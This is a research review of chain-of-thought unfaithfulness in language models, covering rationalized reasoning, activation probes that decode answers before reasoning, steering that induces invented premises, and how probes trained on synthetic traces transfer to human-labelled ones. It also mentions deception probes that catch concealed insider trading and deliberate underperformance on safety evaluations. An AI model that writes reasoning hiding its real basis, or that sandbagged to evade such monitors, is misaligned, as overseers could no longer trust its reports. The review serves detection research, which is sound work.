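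Reversed questions also miss much rationalization. A model with no general lean, or one accurate enough on the relevant facts to answer both versions consistently, can still settle on an answer before writing its reasoning. The method also requires questions with a clear opposite, which most questions don't have.

The method also makes it hard to train or test a detector because each label applies to a pair of questions rather than a single trace. In the river example, the second trace is more obviously suspect, but if a preference for "no" drove both answers, the first trace is a rationalization too, even though its geography and answer are right. The method cannot distinguish that trace from an honest one.

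Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for unfaithful traces with right answers, using 215 problems from the Putnam, a very hard university mathematics competition. They kept only the responses that reached the right answer, had a language model flag clearly illogical steps that the response didn't acknowledge, and reviewed the flagged responses by hand. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every $n$ for which an equation has whole-number solutions. It tried a single example for $n=2$, which failed, and then claimed that "careful examination" ruled out every $n$ from 2 upwards.

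The written steps can't have established that conclusion, so the trace is unfaithful if we take its claim at face value. These shortcuts also aren't just accidents. When the researchers asked for new solutions to problems with confirmed shortcuts, 65% contained one, compared with 18.8% in general. But the model might have guessed the answer at that step instead of starting with it. The method finds gaps in the reasoning, some of which may hide an answer the model already had.

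### Decoding the answer before the reasoning

A model's activations may contain signs that it settled on an answer before it started to reason. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* looked for these signs in five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, using four tasks with two possible answers: spotting anachronisms, logical deduction, and judging whether social behaviour is acceptable and whether sentences about sports are plausible.

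Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the final colon, before the model had written anything. They averaged the activations over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other. With $h$ for the activations on a new question, the probe is

$$w=\mu_{\text{yes}}-\mu_{\text{no}},\qquad \text{score}=\frac{h\cdot w}{\|h\|\,\|w\|}.$$

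The score is high when the activations point in the "yes" direction. The table shows how well the score predicted the model's eventual answer on 500 unseen questions (AUC is the same as AUROC) and how much reasoning improved accuracy, averaged over the five models.

| Task | Probe AUC, lowest to highest | Average gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 1.2 points |
| Social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points |
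| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 9.7 points |

For anachronisms, the probes predict the model's answers almost perfectly, apparently including its mistakes. They can't just be computing the correct answer from the question. Gemma 2 9B answered 87.8% of these questions correctly, so a probe that always predicted the correct answer would have been wrong about the model's answer about one time in eight, and its AUC would have been closer to 0.88 than 0.999.

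The low scores on logical deduction suggest that the models often reach those answers while they reason. The researchers conclude that early answers are generally easier to decode where reasoning is less useful. This fits three of the tasks, but a decodable early answer evidently doesn't mean that the reasoning is useless. In sports, reasoning helped almost as much as in logical deduction, yet most of the probes scored above 0.9. Within logical deduction, the highest AUC belongs to Gemma 2 9B, which gained more from reasoning than any other model, at 24 points.

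To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, the researchers steered the models along it at every generated token. They used questions the model had answered correctly and steered towards the wrong answer. For comparison, they steered equally hard in random directions orthogonal to the probe's. The probe's direction flipped more answers in every case. Random steering also flipped answers, levelling off at around 50%, which is what one would expect from a model so disrupted that it guesses. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, which random steering affected less.

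The most interesting result is the reasoning that came with the flipped answers. In one example, the model had to say whether a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw was plausible. Without steering, it began with a true premise and correctly answered that the sentence was implausible. With steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. The researchers call this *confabulation*, meaning that the conclusion follows from an invented premise. In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. As steering got stronger, the reasoning increasingly combined invented premises with conclusions that didn't follow.

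So steering a model towards an answer can make it invent supporting facts. This doesn't show how often models do the same without steering. The steering also continued while the model was writing its final answer, so it may have partly affected the choice of "yes" or "no" directly. The researchers acknowledge this and don't claim to have changed a belief that the model formed before reasoning.

A 2026 workshop paper, *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks*, reports similar behaviour in models from three families. The researchers found a direction, around the end of each answer choice in the prompt, that reflects whether the model takes that choice to be correct. When they steered along it, the models made up reasoning for whichever choice the steering favoured. They found less post-hoc reasoning on questions that need step-by-step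 mathematics. This is a drawback for training detectors on the answer-first traces from Angdembay and colleagues, who made all of them from mathematics problems, where organic rationalization may be rarest.

### Following the answer through the trace

A probe that reads only the start of a trace will miss a model that reasons honestly at first, settles on an answer halfway through, and then defends it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer throughout the reasoning of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used probes that combine activations from all the tokens so far. They compared these probes with a monitor, another language model that tried to infer the answer from the text up to the same point. They also interrupted the models and made them answer immediately.

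On easy questions from MMLU, the probes could identify the final answer long before the monitor could. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary of the work by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a history question where the probe predicted the answer with high confidence before the prompt had finished. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the options one by one. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the probes and the monitor improved together, which suggests that the text tracked the model's actual progress.

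The type of probe made a large difference. Averaged over all points in the reasoning, the best probes predicted the final answer on MMLU with 88% accuracy. Linear probes that read a single token reached at most 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. A simple probe's failure to find an early answer is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't have one.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when the model is already confident but its text doesn't reveal this. Goodfire adds that the term isn't meant to imply deception. Training rewards these models for reaching right answers, and doesn't particularly reward them for stopping once they have one.

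### An early answer can still have an honest explanation

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2023) argues that if reasoning comes after the conclusion is certain, it can't change the answer, so there is no strong reason to expect it to be faithful. Because such reasoning could still be faithful, a decodable early answer doesn't establish that a trace is a rationalization.

Suppose a model is asked whether "The knight checked his phone before the siege" contains an anachronism. It may immediately recognize that phones and knights don't belong together, and then write that phones didn't exist in the Middle Ages. The explanation comes after the answer but gives the real reason for it. If the model had instead answered "yes" because it recognized the sentence from its training data, the same explanation would be a rationalization. A probe that decodes "yes" before the reasoning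 starts would give both traces the same score.

The early answer may also be provisional. Goodfire describes a Python question on which the model initially leaned towards option B. At step 38 it identified a point about the syntax, and both the text and the probe's prediction moved to option C. If the model had confirmed B instead, the trace would have looked like a justification of an early answer, even though the model had really checked it.

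*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* contains more systematic evidence that early answers can change. When the researchers replaced the models' reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, which suggests that the models rarely needed the written steps. But when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronism task. The probes had predicted the answers on that task almost perfectly, so the models had an answer in advance but still followed the text when it supported a different one.

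Someone collecting organic rationalizations could choose which traces to examine by checking whether the answer can be decoded early, but would need other evidence to label them. If early decodability were enough to label a trace unfaithful, almost every anachronism trace would get that label, leaving hardly any faithful ones for comparison.

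## Testing whether the probes transfer

Probes can learn to separate answer-first traces from genuine ones, but they are useful to an overseer only if they also work on traces that nobody constructed. Angdembay and colleagues tested this by using probes trained on synthetic traces to score the human-labelled traces in FaithCoT-Bench. To their knowledge, nobody had checked synthetic unfaithful traces against human labels before.

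### Training on one kind of trace and scoring another

The researchers trained a probe on one set of traces, froze its weights, and used it to score a different set from the same model. They applied the probe to every set in the same way, so differences in how it was applied can't explain a change in the score.

Wrong-answer and correct-answer cases from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B make four human-labelled test sets, in which a probe gets no credit for spotting mistakes.

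They repeated this at every layer and averaged the AUROC across layers. Averaging dilutes a signal that only a few layers carry. For example, if a toy model's three layers scored 0.70, 0.50 and 0.45 on the new traces, the mean would be only 0.55.

For the p-value, they ran the permutation test described earlier on the layer mean, with 1,000 shuffles in the main tests.

### What probes trained on the human labels can do

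A probe trained on synthetic examples can detect a distinction only if the activations contain it, so it makes sense to look first at probes trained and tested on the human labels.

| Test set | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, wrong answers | 144 | 0.67 on held-out traces |
| Llama, right answers | 163 | 0.759 in cross-validation, but p = .19 |
| Qwen, wrong answers | 126 | no signal detected |
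| Qwen, right answers | 200 | 0.701 in cross-validation, p = .014 |

Each model has one clear success, but on opposite kinds of case. This may reflect a real difference between the models, but sample size is a simpler explanation for part of it. Llama's score on right answers is higher than Qwen's, but it comes from only 26 unfaithful traces, and shuffled labels produced a higher score nearly a fifth of the time.

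Even the successes are modest, but Llama's probe seems to detect something that is hard to infer from the text. A text classifier trained on the human labels scored only 0.446 and 0.474 on wrong-answer cases.

A language-model judge did better than that text classifier. In August 2026, for a revised version of the preprint, Angdembay and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate how unfaithful the reasoning in each response was, given the question but not the correct answer. The judge's AUROC on Llama's wrong-answer cases was 0.599, compared with 0.656 for the probe, recalculated for this comparison. The two sets of ratings had almost no correlation (0.05), and averaging them raised the AUROC to 0.699. The 95% interval for the improvement over the judge alone is 0.02 to 0.19, so the gain could be very small.

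Angdembay and colleagues also steered Llama along the "unfaithful" direction from its wrong-answer cases, using 51 held-out multiple-choice traces. At the strongest setting, this changed 11 answers, while steering equally strongly in a random direction changed 4. Steering the opposite way changed 8 answers, fewer than the 10 changed in the random-direction comparison. They call this weak evidence, which is fair, since they compared against only one random direction.

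A score of about 0.7 is therefore a reasonable benchmark for a synthetic probe. A synthetic probe could score higher, because the human-label probes had so few examples to learn from. Five-fold cross-validation on Llama's wrong-answer cases leaves about 115 traces for training, and the answer-first set has 229.

### From wrong answers to right ones

Angdembay and colleagues also trained probes on the human-labelled wrong-answer cases and tested them on the correct-answer cases, and vice versa. The layer means were between 0.52 and 0.57 for both models in both directions, and none was significant.

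In this comparison, the training and test traces come from the same model, benchmark and annotators. If transfer is undetectable even under these conditions, then when a synthetic probe fails on human-labelled traces, its synthetic training data isn't necessarily the cause.

Angdembay and colleagues hypothesize that unfaithful mistakes and rationalizations of right answers are different phenomena, which the models encode along different directions. The evidence for this is thin. All the layer means are slightly above 0.5, which is consistent with weak transfer, and some of the probes were trained on as few as 26 unfaithful examples.

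Some outside evidence suggests that traces with right answers differ from other traces. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) compares faithfulness over all of a model's traces with faithfulness over only the correct ones. For GLM-5.3, on 1,000 traces, the measured rate rises from 50.7% to 58.1% when only correct traces count. The number of operations in a problem accounts for part of this gap, which suggests that keeping only right answers also changes the mix of problems. For two other models, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. The answer-first and hint-flip training sets are filtered in a similar way, since both contain only right answers.

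### Synthetic probes on human-labelled traces

The table below shows the main results. The hint-flip probes in it and all the answer-first probes were trained on mathematics problems. The p-values are for the layer means.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Layer mean | p | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | answer-first | wrong answers | 0.431 | not significant | 0.531 |
| Llama | answer-first | right answers | 0.557 | .116 | 0.640 |
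| Qwen | answer-first | right answers | 0.517 | .37 | 0.702 |
| Llama | hint-flip | wrong answers | 0.616 | .017 | 0.694 |
| Llama | hint-flip | right answers | 0.555 | .108 | 0.634 |
| Qwen | hint-flip | wrong answers | 0.484 | .741 | 0.583 |
| Qwen | hint-flip | right answers | 0.425 | .930 | 0.561 |

None of the answer-first probes transferred detectably. On Llama's wrong-answer cases, they ranked the traces slightly worse than chance. The only significant result of the seven comes from hint-flip traces.

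A trivial fault in the procedure is unlikely to explain the failures, because the probes can transfer somewhat between two synthetic sets made in different ways. When Angdembay and colleagues tested Llama's answer-first probes on hint-flip traces, and its hint-flip probes on answer-first traces, the layer means were 0.61 to 0.63.

### Could the test have detected transfer?

According to the preprint's abstract, answer-first traces "transfer to neither annotated regime", meaning neither the wrong-answer nor the correct-answer cases. The data can't support so strong a claim about the correct-answer cases.

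The correct-answer cases are the natural target for answer-first probes, because every answer-first trace ends in a right answer. Shen and colleagues define post-hoc reasoning as steps that a model constructs "to rationalize a predetermined answer", which is close to how answer-first traces are made. But few of the correct-answer cases are unfaithful.

If a detector's scores have nothing to do with the labels, its AUROC on $m$ unfaithful and $n$ faithful traces varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

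$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}.$$

Llama has 137 faithful traces to go with its 26 unfaithful ones, which gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{164}{12\times 26\times 137}}\approx 0.062.$$

About 95% of useless detectors would then score within 1.96 standard deviations of 0.5, or between 0.38 and 0.62. For Qwen, with 48 unfaithful and 152 faithful traces, the range is 0.41 to 0.59. These ranges are for a single fixed detector. They are only approximate for a layer mean, which can vary somewhat less because chance errors at different layers may offset each other.

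The answer-first scores of 0.557 and 0.517 are well inside these ranges, but so are many scores that a modestly useful probe would get. On Llama's correct-answer cases, a single detector would need to score an AUROC of about 0.60 to reach significance at the 0.05 level in a one-sided test. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.60 would fail to reach significance about half the time on those cases, and about a third of the time in the Qwen test.

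A researcher would need about 60 unfaithful traces and five times as many faithful ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC of 0.60. That is more than twice what Llama has.

Qwen's best layer is another reason not to dismiss transfer. The answer-first probe at that layer scored 0.702 on the correct-answer cases, almost the same as the 0.701 for Qwen's probes trained on the human labels. The p-value was .062 after correction for choosing the best layer. This could easily be luck, but it could also happen if a few layers carried a real signal and averaging across layers diluted it.

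The result on Llama's wrong-answer cases is more informative. If those 144 traces divide about evenly between faithful and unfaithful, the standard deviation is about 0.048, so the AUROC of 0.431 is consistent with guessing but hard to reconcile with a true value much above 0.53. Strong transfer is therefore unlikely in these cases. On the correct-answer cases, where rationalization seems most relevant, the study detected no transfer but could well have missed a moderate amount.

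### The one significant result

Llama's hint-flip probes averaged 0.616 across layers on the wrong-answer cases (p = .017). Their best layer scored 0.694 (p = .049 after correction for choosing it). Angdembay and colleagues treat the layer-mean tests on wrong-answer cases, one for each model, as their confirmatory tests. Holm's correction doubles the smaller of the two p-values, raising Llama's from .017 to .034.

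The paper describes these tests as pre-specified but also calls the wrong-answer target a surprise, because hint-flip traces end in right answers. It is a little odd to choose a surprising target in advance and leave out the obvious one. If the family of tests had included both targets for both models, the correction would have multiplied .017 by four, giving .068.

The effect also depends on how the activations are prepared. When Angdembay and colleagues left out PCA and rescaled the activations to fit the new traces, the hint-flip probes still outscored the answer-first probes, with 0.56 to 0.57 compared with 0.45. The researchers call the effect robust for this reason, but the change removed nearly half of the hint-flip probes' advantage over guessing.

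The contrast between hint-flip and answer-first probes is probably real on Llama's wrong-answer cases. The layer means differ by 0.185, and if the errors in the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.07. But on Llama's correct-answer cases, the two kinds of probe scored almost the same, 0.557 for answer-first and 0.555 for hint-flip. On Qwen's correct-answer cases, the answer-first probes did better, though neither score was significant. The evidence that hint-flip traces make better training data therefore comes from one group of 144 traces, written by one model.

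It also isn't clear that the hint-flip probes are better at finding unfaithful mistakes than at finding rationalizations of right answers. Llama's two scores, 0.616 and 0.555, differ by less than one standard error, so the difference between them isn't significant, even though only one of the scores is.

### Difficulty, wording and accidental flips

The hint-flip probes may partly be detecting hard questions. Perhaps Llama also reasons less faithfully on hard questions, and that is all that transfers.

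To check, Angdembay and colleagues ran the same transfer test with their question-only probe, which had beaten chance within the hint-flip set. On Llama's wrong-answer cases, its mean across layers was 0.413, and even its best layer reached only 0.511. Qwen's question-only probe scored 0.503. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the difficulty explanation. It is weaker evidence against a version in which the difficulty shows only as the model works, for example when it hesitates or tries several methods, because the question-only probe doesn't see that work.

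Differences in wording could also explain the transfer, since a text classifier could partly separate the hint-flip set. The features used by the text classifier trained on the human labels are unlikely to be the explanation, though, because it did no better than guessing on wrong-answer cases. A more direct check would be to train a text classifier, preferably a stronger one, on hint-flip traces and test it on the human-labelled ones.

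Many of Llama's apparent hint-flips may also have been accidents, so Angdembay and colleagues repeated the transfer test on the 47 traces in the strict subset, where the flips are more likely to depend on the hint. The layer mean was 0.596, close to the original 0.616 but no longer significant (p = .078). The best layer scored 0.699 (p = .066).

They argue that if accidental flips had caused the transfer, the score would have fallen towards 0.5 once these were removed. The argument is reasonable, and the strict result is mildly encouraging. But with so few training examples, the new score is too uncertain to show that the effect stayed the same size. One might also have expected cleaner labels to improve transfer. For Qwen, whose strict subset has only 20 traces, the layer mean was 0.494.

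### Training on logic questions instead

Angdembay and colleagues then trained hint-flip probes on LogiQA, the set of logic questions. Llama's probes no longer transferred to any of the human-labelled groups, and even on human-labelled traces from LogiQA itself their layer mean was 0.429. Qwen's probes, which had failed when trained on mathematics, scored 0.553 on Qwen's wrong-answer cases (p = .046) and 0.599 on its human-labelled LogiQA traces (p = .016).

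Qwen may have improved because LogiQA gave it 129 hint-flip traces to learn from, compared with 70 from mathematics. A larger sample can't explain Llama's result, since Llama also had more examples from LogiQA (231 compared with 185) but lost the transfer. Angdembay and colleagues say they can't fully separate the effects of subject, sample size and statistical power.

The paper rightly calls these results exploratory. Qwen's p-values are not corrected for testing three groups of traces. With Holm's method, .016 becomes .048 and .046 becomes at least .092. Also counting Llama's three tests would raise the .016 to .096. The LogiQA test group has just 37 traces, on which a single useless detector could score anywhere from about 0.31 to 0.69. The layer mean varies less, but this is still a very small group to base a claim on.

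If Qwen's result is real, it helps explain why earlier probes trained on Qwen's human-labelled wrong-answer cases found no signal. A probe trained elsewhere could find a signal only if one existed, so the earlier probes would have failed for lack of data. Lack of data could also explain some of the failed transfers from answer-first traces.

It would be more worrying if the reversal were just noise, because the same noise could have produced Llama's original success. Detector builders can't yet predict which kind of hint-flip trace will work for a given model. Angdembay and colleagues discovered that the mathematics set was the right choice for Llama but not for Qwen only by testing on human-labelled traces.

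### Later work

No independent replication of the transfer test seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The August revision of the preprint still uses the same human-labelled benchmark. Some later studies are relevant to parts of the result.

Wang and colleagues trained probes on the labels in FaithCoT-Bench using activations from Qwen3, which wrote none of the benchmark's traces. Their results varied greatly with the source of the questions and the token the probe read.

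| Questions | AUROC, middle token | AUROC, last token |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.683 | 0.788 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.424 | 0.594 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.798 | 0.605 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (biomedical) | 0.551 | 0.549 |

A probe that reads only the end of the trace, as Angdembay and colleagues' probes do, seems to miss much of the signal on TruthfulQA. Such a probe does best on algebra, the only one of these sources that also supplied answer-first traces. Testing transfer on only the human-labelled algebra traces would match the subject better but leave even fewer examples. Wang and colleagues also don't separate right answers from wrong ones, so some of these scores may come from detecting mistakes.

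Nguyen and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a model acknowledges a planted hint, and found that the probes did worse when they had to cover more than one setting. On hard science questions, probes for a single kind of hint scored 0.61 to 0.70, while probes trained on several kinds of hints or several datasets together scored about 0.57 to 0.60. These figures come from whichever layer scored best on the test set, so they are somewhat too high.

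Steering vectors depended less than probes on the examples used to make them. In Gemma-3 12B, a vector made from one kind of hint increased acknowledgement of another kind about as much as a vector made for that other kind. The size of the effect depended mainly on where Nguyen and colleagues applied the vector, whereas the source of the training traces made a large difference to Angdembay and colleagues' probes. A direction can evidently change what a model writes in many settings without being a good detector in all of them.

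Mohammad and colleagues tested faithfulness detectors on new subjects, models and languages, and report that every existing detector lost at least 0.15 AUROC. Transfer between models was worst from open-weight to closed models, with scores of 0.52 to 0.60. These experiments don't test transfer from synthetic to organic rationalization. The preprint also warrants some caution, partly because it describes its main comparison method as an ensemble of four random seeds in some places and of four detectors in another.

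The most relevant finding from Mohammad and colleagues is that more than 80% of the instability in the detectors' verdicts came from random seeds, not from the change of setting. They had predicted that the setting would matter much more. Angdembay and colleagues used fixed seeds, so chance variation in the generated training traces could have affected both their failed transfers and their one success. Regenerating the answer-first and hint-flip sets with several seeds would show how much, without requiring new human labels.

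## Why answer-first probes may miss organic rationalization

Small samples may explain part of the answer-first probes' failure. But on Llama's wrong-answer cases, these probes did slightly worse than guessing while the hint-flip probes did better, so sample size is probably not the only cause. Several other explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true. Nobody seems to have run the experiments that would distinguish between them.

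### Explaining on request

The probes may have learned to recognise when a model is explaining something because a user asked it to, since the request for convincing reasoning and the "unfaithful" label always appeared together in the training set.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this kind of overlap *perfect aliasing* and gives an extreme example. In a simple game, a model must tell a secret bit (0 or 1) to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations can't learn to tell them apart. Jayabahu trained such a probe on a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to play the game. Its AUROC for identifying the true bit in conversations with rivals was 0.006, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The second probe had about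 twice as many training examples, but its success shows that the information needed to identify the true bit was available.

In a separate control, Jayabahu trained probes to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones, then inserted responses that stated no value and so couldn't be lies. The probes still separated the two instructions. An answer-first probe might likewise respond to traces of an instruction, whether or not the model rationalized.

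The answer-first probes must detect more than a request for a convincing explanation, because they partly separated hint-flip traces from genuine ones even though neither set of prompts asked for one.

The test mentioned earlier, asking for convincing reasoning without supplying the answer, could refute the hypothesis. If the probe scored the resulting traces as low as the genuine ones, it wouldn't be detecting the request.

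### What deleting the answer removes

Angdembay and colleagues deleted the supplied answer before they recorded the activations, so the probe could learn only from the marks that the answer had left on the wording. While the model writes an answer-first trace, its activations depend on the question $q$, the supplied answer $a$ and the text written so far, $r_{\le t}$. When it rereads the trace, the answer has dropped out:

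$$h_t^{\text{writing}}=F(q,a,r_{\le t}),\qquad h_t^{\text{rereading}}=F(q,r_{\le t}).$$

If the model wrote exactly the same solution with and without the answer, the two traces would produce identical activations when the model reread them, and no probe could tell them apart.

In organic rationalization, the source of the answer is still available to the model as it reasons. For example, if a model recalls the answer 79 from a near-identical egg problem in its training data, it may recall 79 again when it rereads the question, and its activations may reflect this. In an answer-first trace, the source is gone, so the probe can't learn what having an answer in advance looks like inside the model.

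However, Angdembay and colleagues also deleted the hints from their hint-flip traces, and Llama's hint-flip probes still transferred, so deletion alone can't explain why the answer-first probes did worse.

One could test the hypothesis by training a probe on activations recorded while the model writes, with the answer still in the prompt, and then using it to score the human-labelled traces. The prompts for genuine traces would need to contain the same number in a harmless role, such as a page number, so that the probe doesn't merely learn to detect the answer. If this probe also failed, the deletion would probably not be the main problem.

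### Mathematics as a training subject

All the answer-first traces come from mathematics problems, where researchers have found less post-hoc reasoning. Models often can't answer these problems without working through them, so they have less to rationalize.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) reports that Llama3-8B got 29.1% of AQuA algebra questions right when it chose an answer directly, not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. With reasoning, it got 48.0% right. On CommonsenseQA, reasoning raised its accuracy only from 70.5% to 74.2%, and slightly lowered Mistral-7B's. A model that is given the answer to an algebra problem therefore knows the right answer before doing any of the work, which seldom happens naturally. A model that isn't given the answer could still settle early on a wrong one.

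The hint-flip results don't fit this explanation well. Llama's hint-flip probes transferred when trained on math problems but not when trained on logic questions.

There may also be a mismatch within mathematics. In Angdembay and colleagues' study, the GPT-4o-mini judge was much better at spotting unfaithful traces in algebra than in the other three subjects. Its AUROC on wrong-answer cases was 0.880 for algebra and 0.604 to 0.636 for the others. On right-answer cases, it was 0.905 for algebra and at most 0.799 for the others. So the algebra traces that experts marked as unfaithful often have flaws that a reader can see, whereas models given the answer-first instruction are told to write reasoning without visible flaws.

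To test whether the choice of subject limits transfer, one could make answer-first traces from logic and general-knowledge questions, with the same instructions and number of traces. If transfer didn't improve, the choice of subject would be a poor explanation.

### Several kinds of unfaithfulness

A probe for one kind of unfaithfulness may miss the others. In FaithCoT-Bench, experts attributed fewer than half of the unfaithful cases to post-hoc reasoning.

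Hidden information may nudge the reasoning without fixing the answer in advance. For example, a hint towards option C might raise the chance that the model writes a sentence favouring C from 5% to 10%. Over a long trace, enough of these sentences can lead the model to C.

Proponents of this view tested it on traces in which R1-Qwen-14B, a distilled reasoning model, had followed a hint to a wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the opening sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint, let the model continue 100 times, and counted how often it reached the hinted answer. It generally did so more often when they copied more sentences. The written steps therefore helped produce the answer, even though they didn't mention the hint. In an answer-first trace, by contrast, the model has the whole answer from the first word. A probe that learned to detect an answer fixed in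 advance might miss traces in which a hint influenced the answer through the reasoning steps.

Wan and colleagues describe a related process, which they compare to confirmation bias in people. They estimate a model's beliefs from the probabilities $P(A_i\mid Q)$ that it gives to the $n$ options when it answers directly, and measure how undecided it is with a normalised entropy:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(A_i\mid Q)\log P(A_i\mid Q).$$

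This is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when the options are equally likely. With four options, probabilities of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.42, which indicates a fairly strong belief, while 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.92.

When Mistral-7B strongly favored one answer to a commonsense question before reasoning, its reasoning was shorter, usually supported that answer, and gave fewer reasons to reject the alternatives. The FaithCoT-Bench experts also treated neglect of the alternatives as one of the main signs of post-hoc reasoning.

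Models were also less likely to follow reasoning once it was written when their beliefs were strong. Wan and colleagues gave OLMo2-7B reasoning written by Mistral-7B that contradicted OLMo's answer. On CommonsenseQA, OLMo adopted the conclusion of that reasoning in 50% of cases when its belief was strong and 77.6% when its belief was weak.

Wan and colleagues report that models with strong beliefs more often gave the same answer with and without reasoning, while models with weak beliefs more often gave an answer that didn't match their written reasoning. People call both patterns unfaithful, but the first is more common when the model is confident and the second when it is not. A model that has been told the answer is presumably confident. If an answer-first probe learned to associate confidence with unfaithfulness, it might catch some confident rationalizations but would wrongly score the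 hesitant cases as more faithful. This is speculative, and the evidence is correlational and comes from three fairly small models.

The FaithCoT-Bench experts recorded why they judged each trace unfaithful, which makes it easy to check whether the mixture of kinds of unfaithfulness is the problem. A researcher could score the answer-first probes on only the cases marked as post-hoc. If the probes still failed, the other kinds couldn't explain the failure, though the sample would be even smaller.

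### How the directions compare

Angdembay and colleagues also compared the directions in Llama's activations that separate unfaithful from faithful traces. For each set of traces, they subtracted the average activations for the faithful traces from those for the unfaithful ones. They then measured the cosine between the resulting directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite.

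The answer-first and hint-flip directions were fairly similar, with an average cosine of +0.63 (p = .001). The answer-first direction pointed weakly away from the human-labelled one (−0.32). The hint-flip direction was roughly perpendicular to the human-labelled one (−0.11, not significant).

Some of the +0.63 similarity between the two synthetic directions could come from their shared starting point. Both start from the average of genuine traces, which the same model wrote for the same kinds of problem. Three points that are equally far apart form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions leaving any corner have a cosine of 0.5, even if the points at the other ends have nothing special in common.

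A two-dimensional map helps explain how the hint-flip probes could transfer to human-labelled traces even though the two directions aren't aligned. Suppose a trace's east–west position represents something that varies a lot, such as how polished the text sounds, and its north–south position represents something that varies half as much. The table gives the invented distance from the average faithful trace to the average unfaithful one.

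| Traces | Distance east | Distance north |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-first | 4 | 0 |
| Hint-flip | 3 | 1 |
| Human-labelled | −1 | 2 |

The two synthetic directions, hint-flip and answer-first, point mostly east. The human-labelled direction points north and slightly west, so it is nearly perpendicular to the hint-flip direction (cosine −0.14) and points partly away from the answer-first direction (cosine −0.45).

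A well-trained probe doesn't just measure how far a trace lies along the main direction. It gives more weight to a feature that varies little, because a small difference there is more informative. If the two features are independent, the best weight for each is the distance divided by the variance. With standard deviations of 4 and 2, the hint-flip probe's weights are 3/16 = 0.19 for east and 1/4 = 0.25 for north. On average, it scores human-labelled unfaithful traces higher than faithful ones by

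$$(-1)(0.19)+(2)(0.25)=0.31.$$

The answer-first probe has a weight of 4/16 = 0.25 for east and 0 for north, so it scores the unfaithful traces 0.25 lower. If the positions follow bell curves, the AUROCs on human-labelled traces are 0.60 for the hint-flip probe and 0.43 for the answer-first probe. These are close to the real layer means of 0.616 and 0.431 only because the numbers in the table were chosen to match them.

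Angdembay and colleagues similarly conclude that the transfer depends on lower-variance components and not on the large direction the synthetic sets share. They don't know what those components represent. They tried to break the transferred direction into interpretable parts with sparse autoencoders, but the autoencoders captured at most 49% of the variation in the activations. A more direct test would be to remove the large shared direction from the activations and retrain the probes. If this explanation is right, the hint-flip probes should still transfer.

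### Could low confidence be the shared factor?

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that in both hint-flip traces and unfaithful mistakes, the written reasoning may not have produced the answer that the model would have reached on its own. They accept that this is only an interpretation of the human-labelled traces. It is also doubtful for the many hint-flip traces that may be accidental.

Low confidence is a simpler possible explanation. The hint-flip traces come from problems the model had just failed, and the genuine traces come from problems it had solved, so a probe trained on them may learn to detect low confidence. If unfaithful mistakes also show lower confidence than honest ones, as Wan and colleagues' results suggest, that probe would transfer to them. An answer-first probe wouldn't, because a model that already has the answer is unlikely to show low confidence.

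The question-only control doesn't rule this out, because a model may lose confidence only while working through the problem, for example when two of its equations contradict each other.

There is some evidence against the idea. A text classifier trained on hint-flip traces scored only 0.476 on Llama's wrong-answer cases (95% interval 0.382 to 0.573), so any hesitation would have to be hard to see in the words, though the classifier was rather weak. In the R1-Qwen-14B experiments, traces written under a hint contained fewer words like "wait" and "maybe" than traces written without one, whereas hesitation would be expected to produce more. The strict subset of hint-flip traces contains the hardest problems, yet training on it didn't improve transfer.

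To test this, a researcher could have the model answer each human-labelled question many times and use the agreement among its answers as a measure of confidence. The hint-flip probe could then be scored on faithful and unfaithful traces with similar confidence. If it still separated them, confidence wouldn't be the explanation.

### Deception probes trained on instructions

Other detectors trained on instructed examples have transferred much better, so the failure here isn't inevitable. The best-known is a deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The training examples pair the same factual statement with an instruction to pretend to be honest or to pretend to be deceptive, and the probe learns to tell which instruction the model received. It ignores the last five tokens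 of each statement so that it can't rely on whether the statement is true. The probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as detecting concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations.

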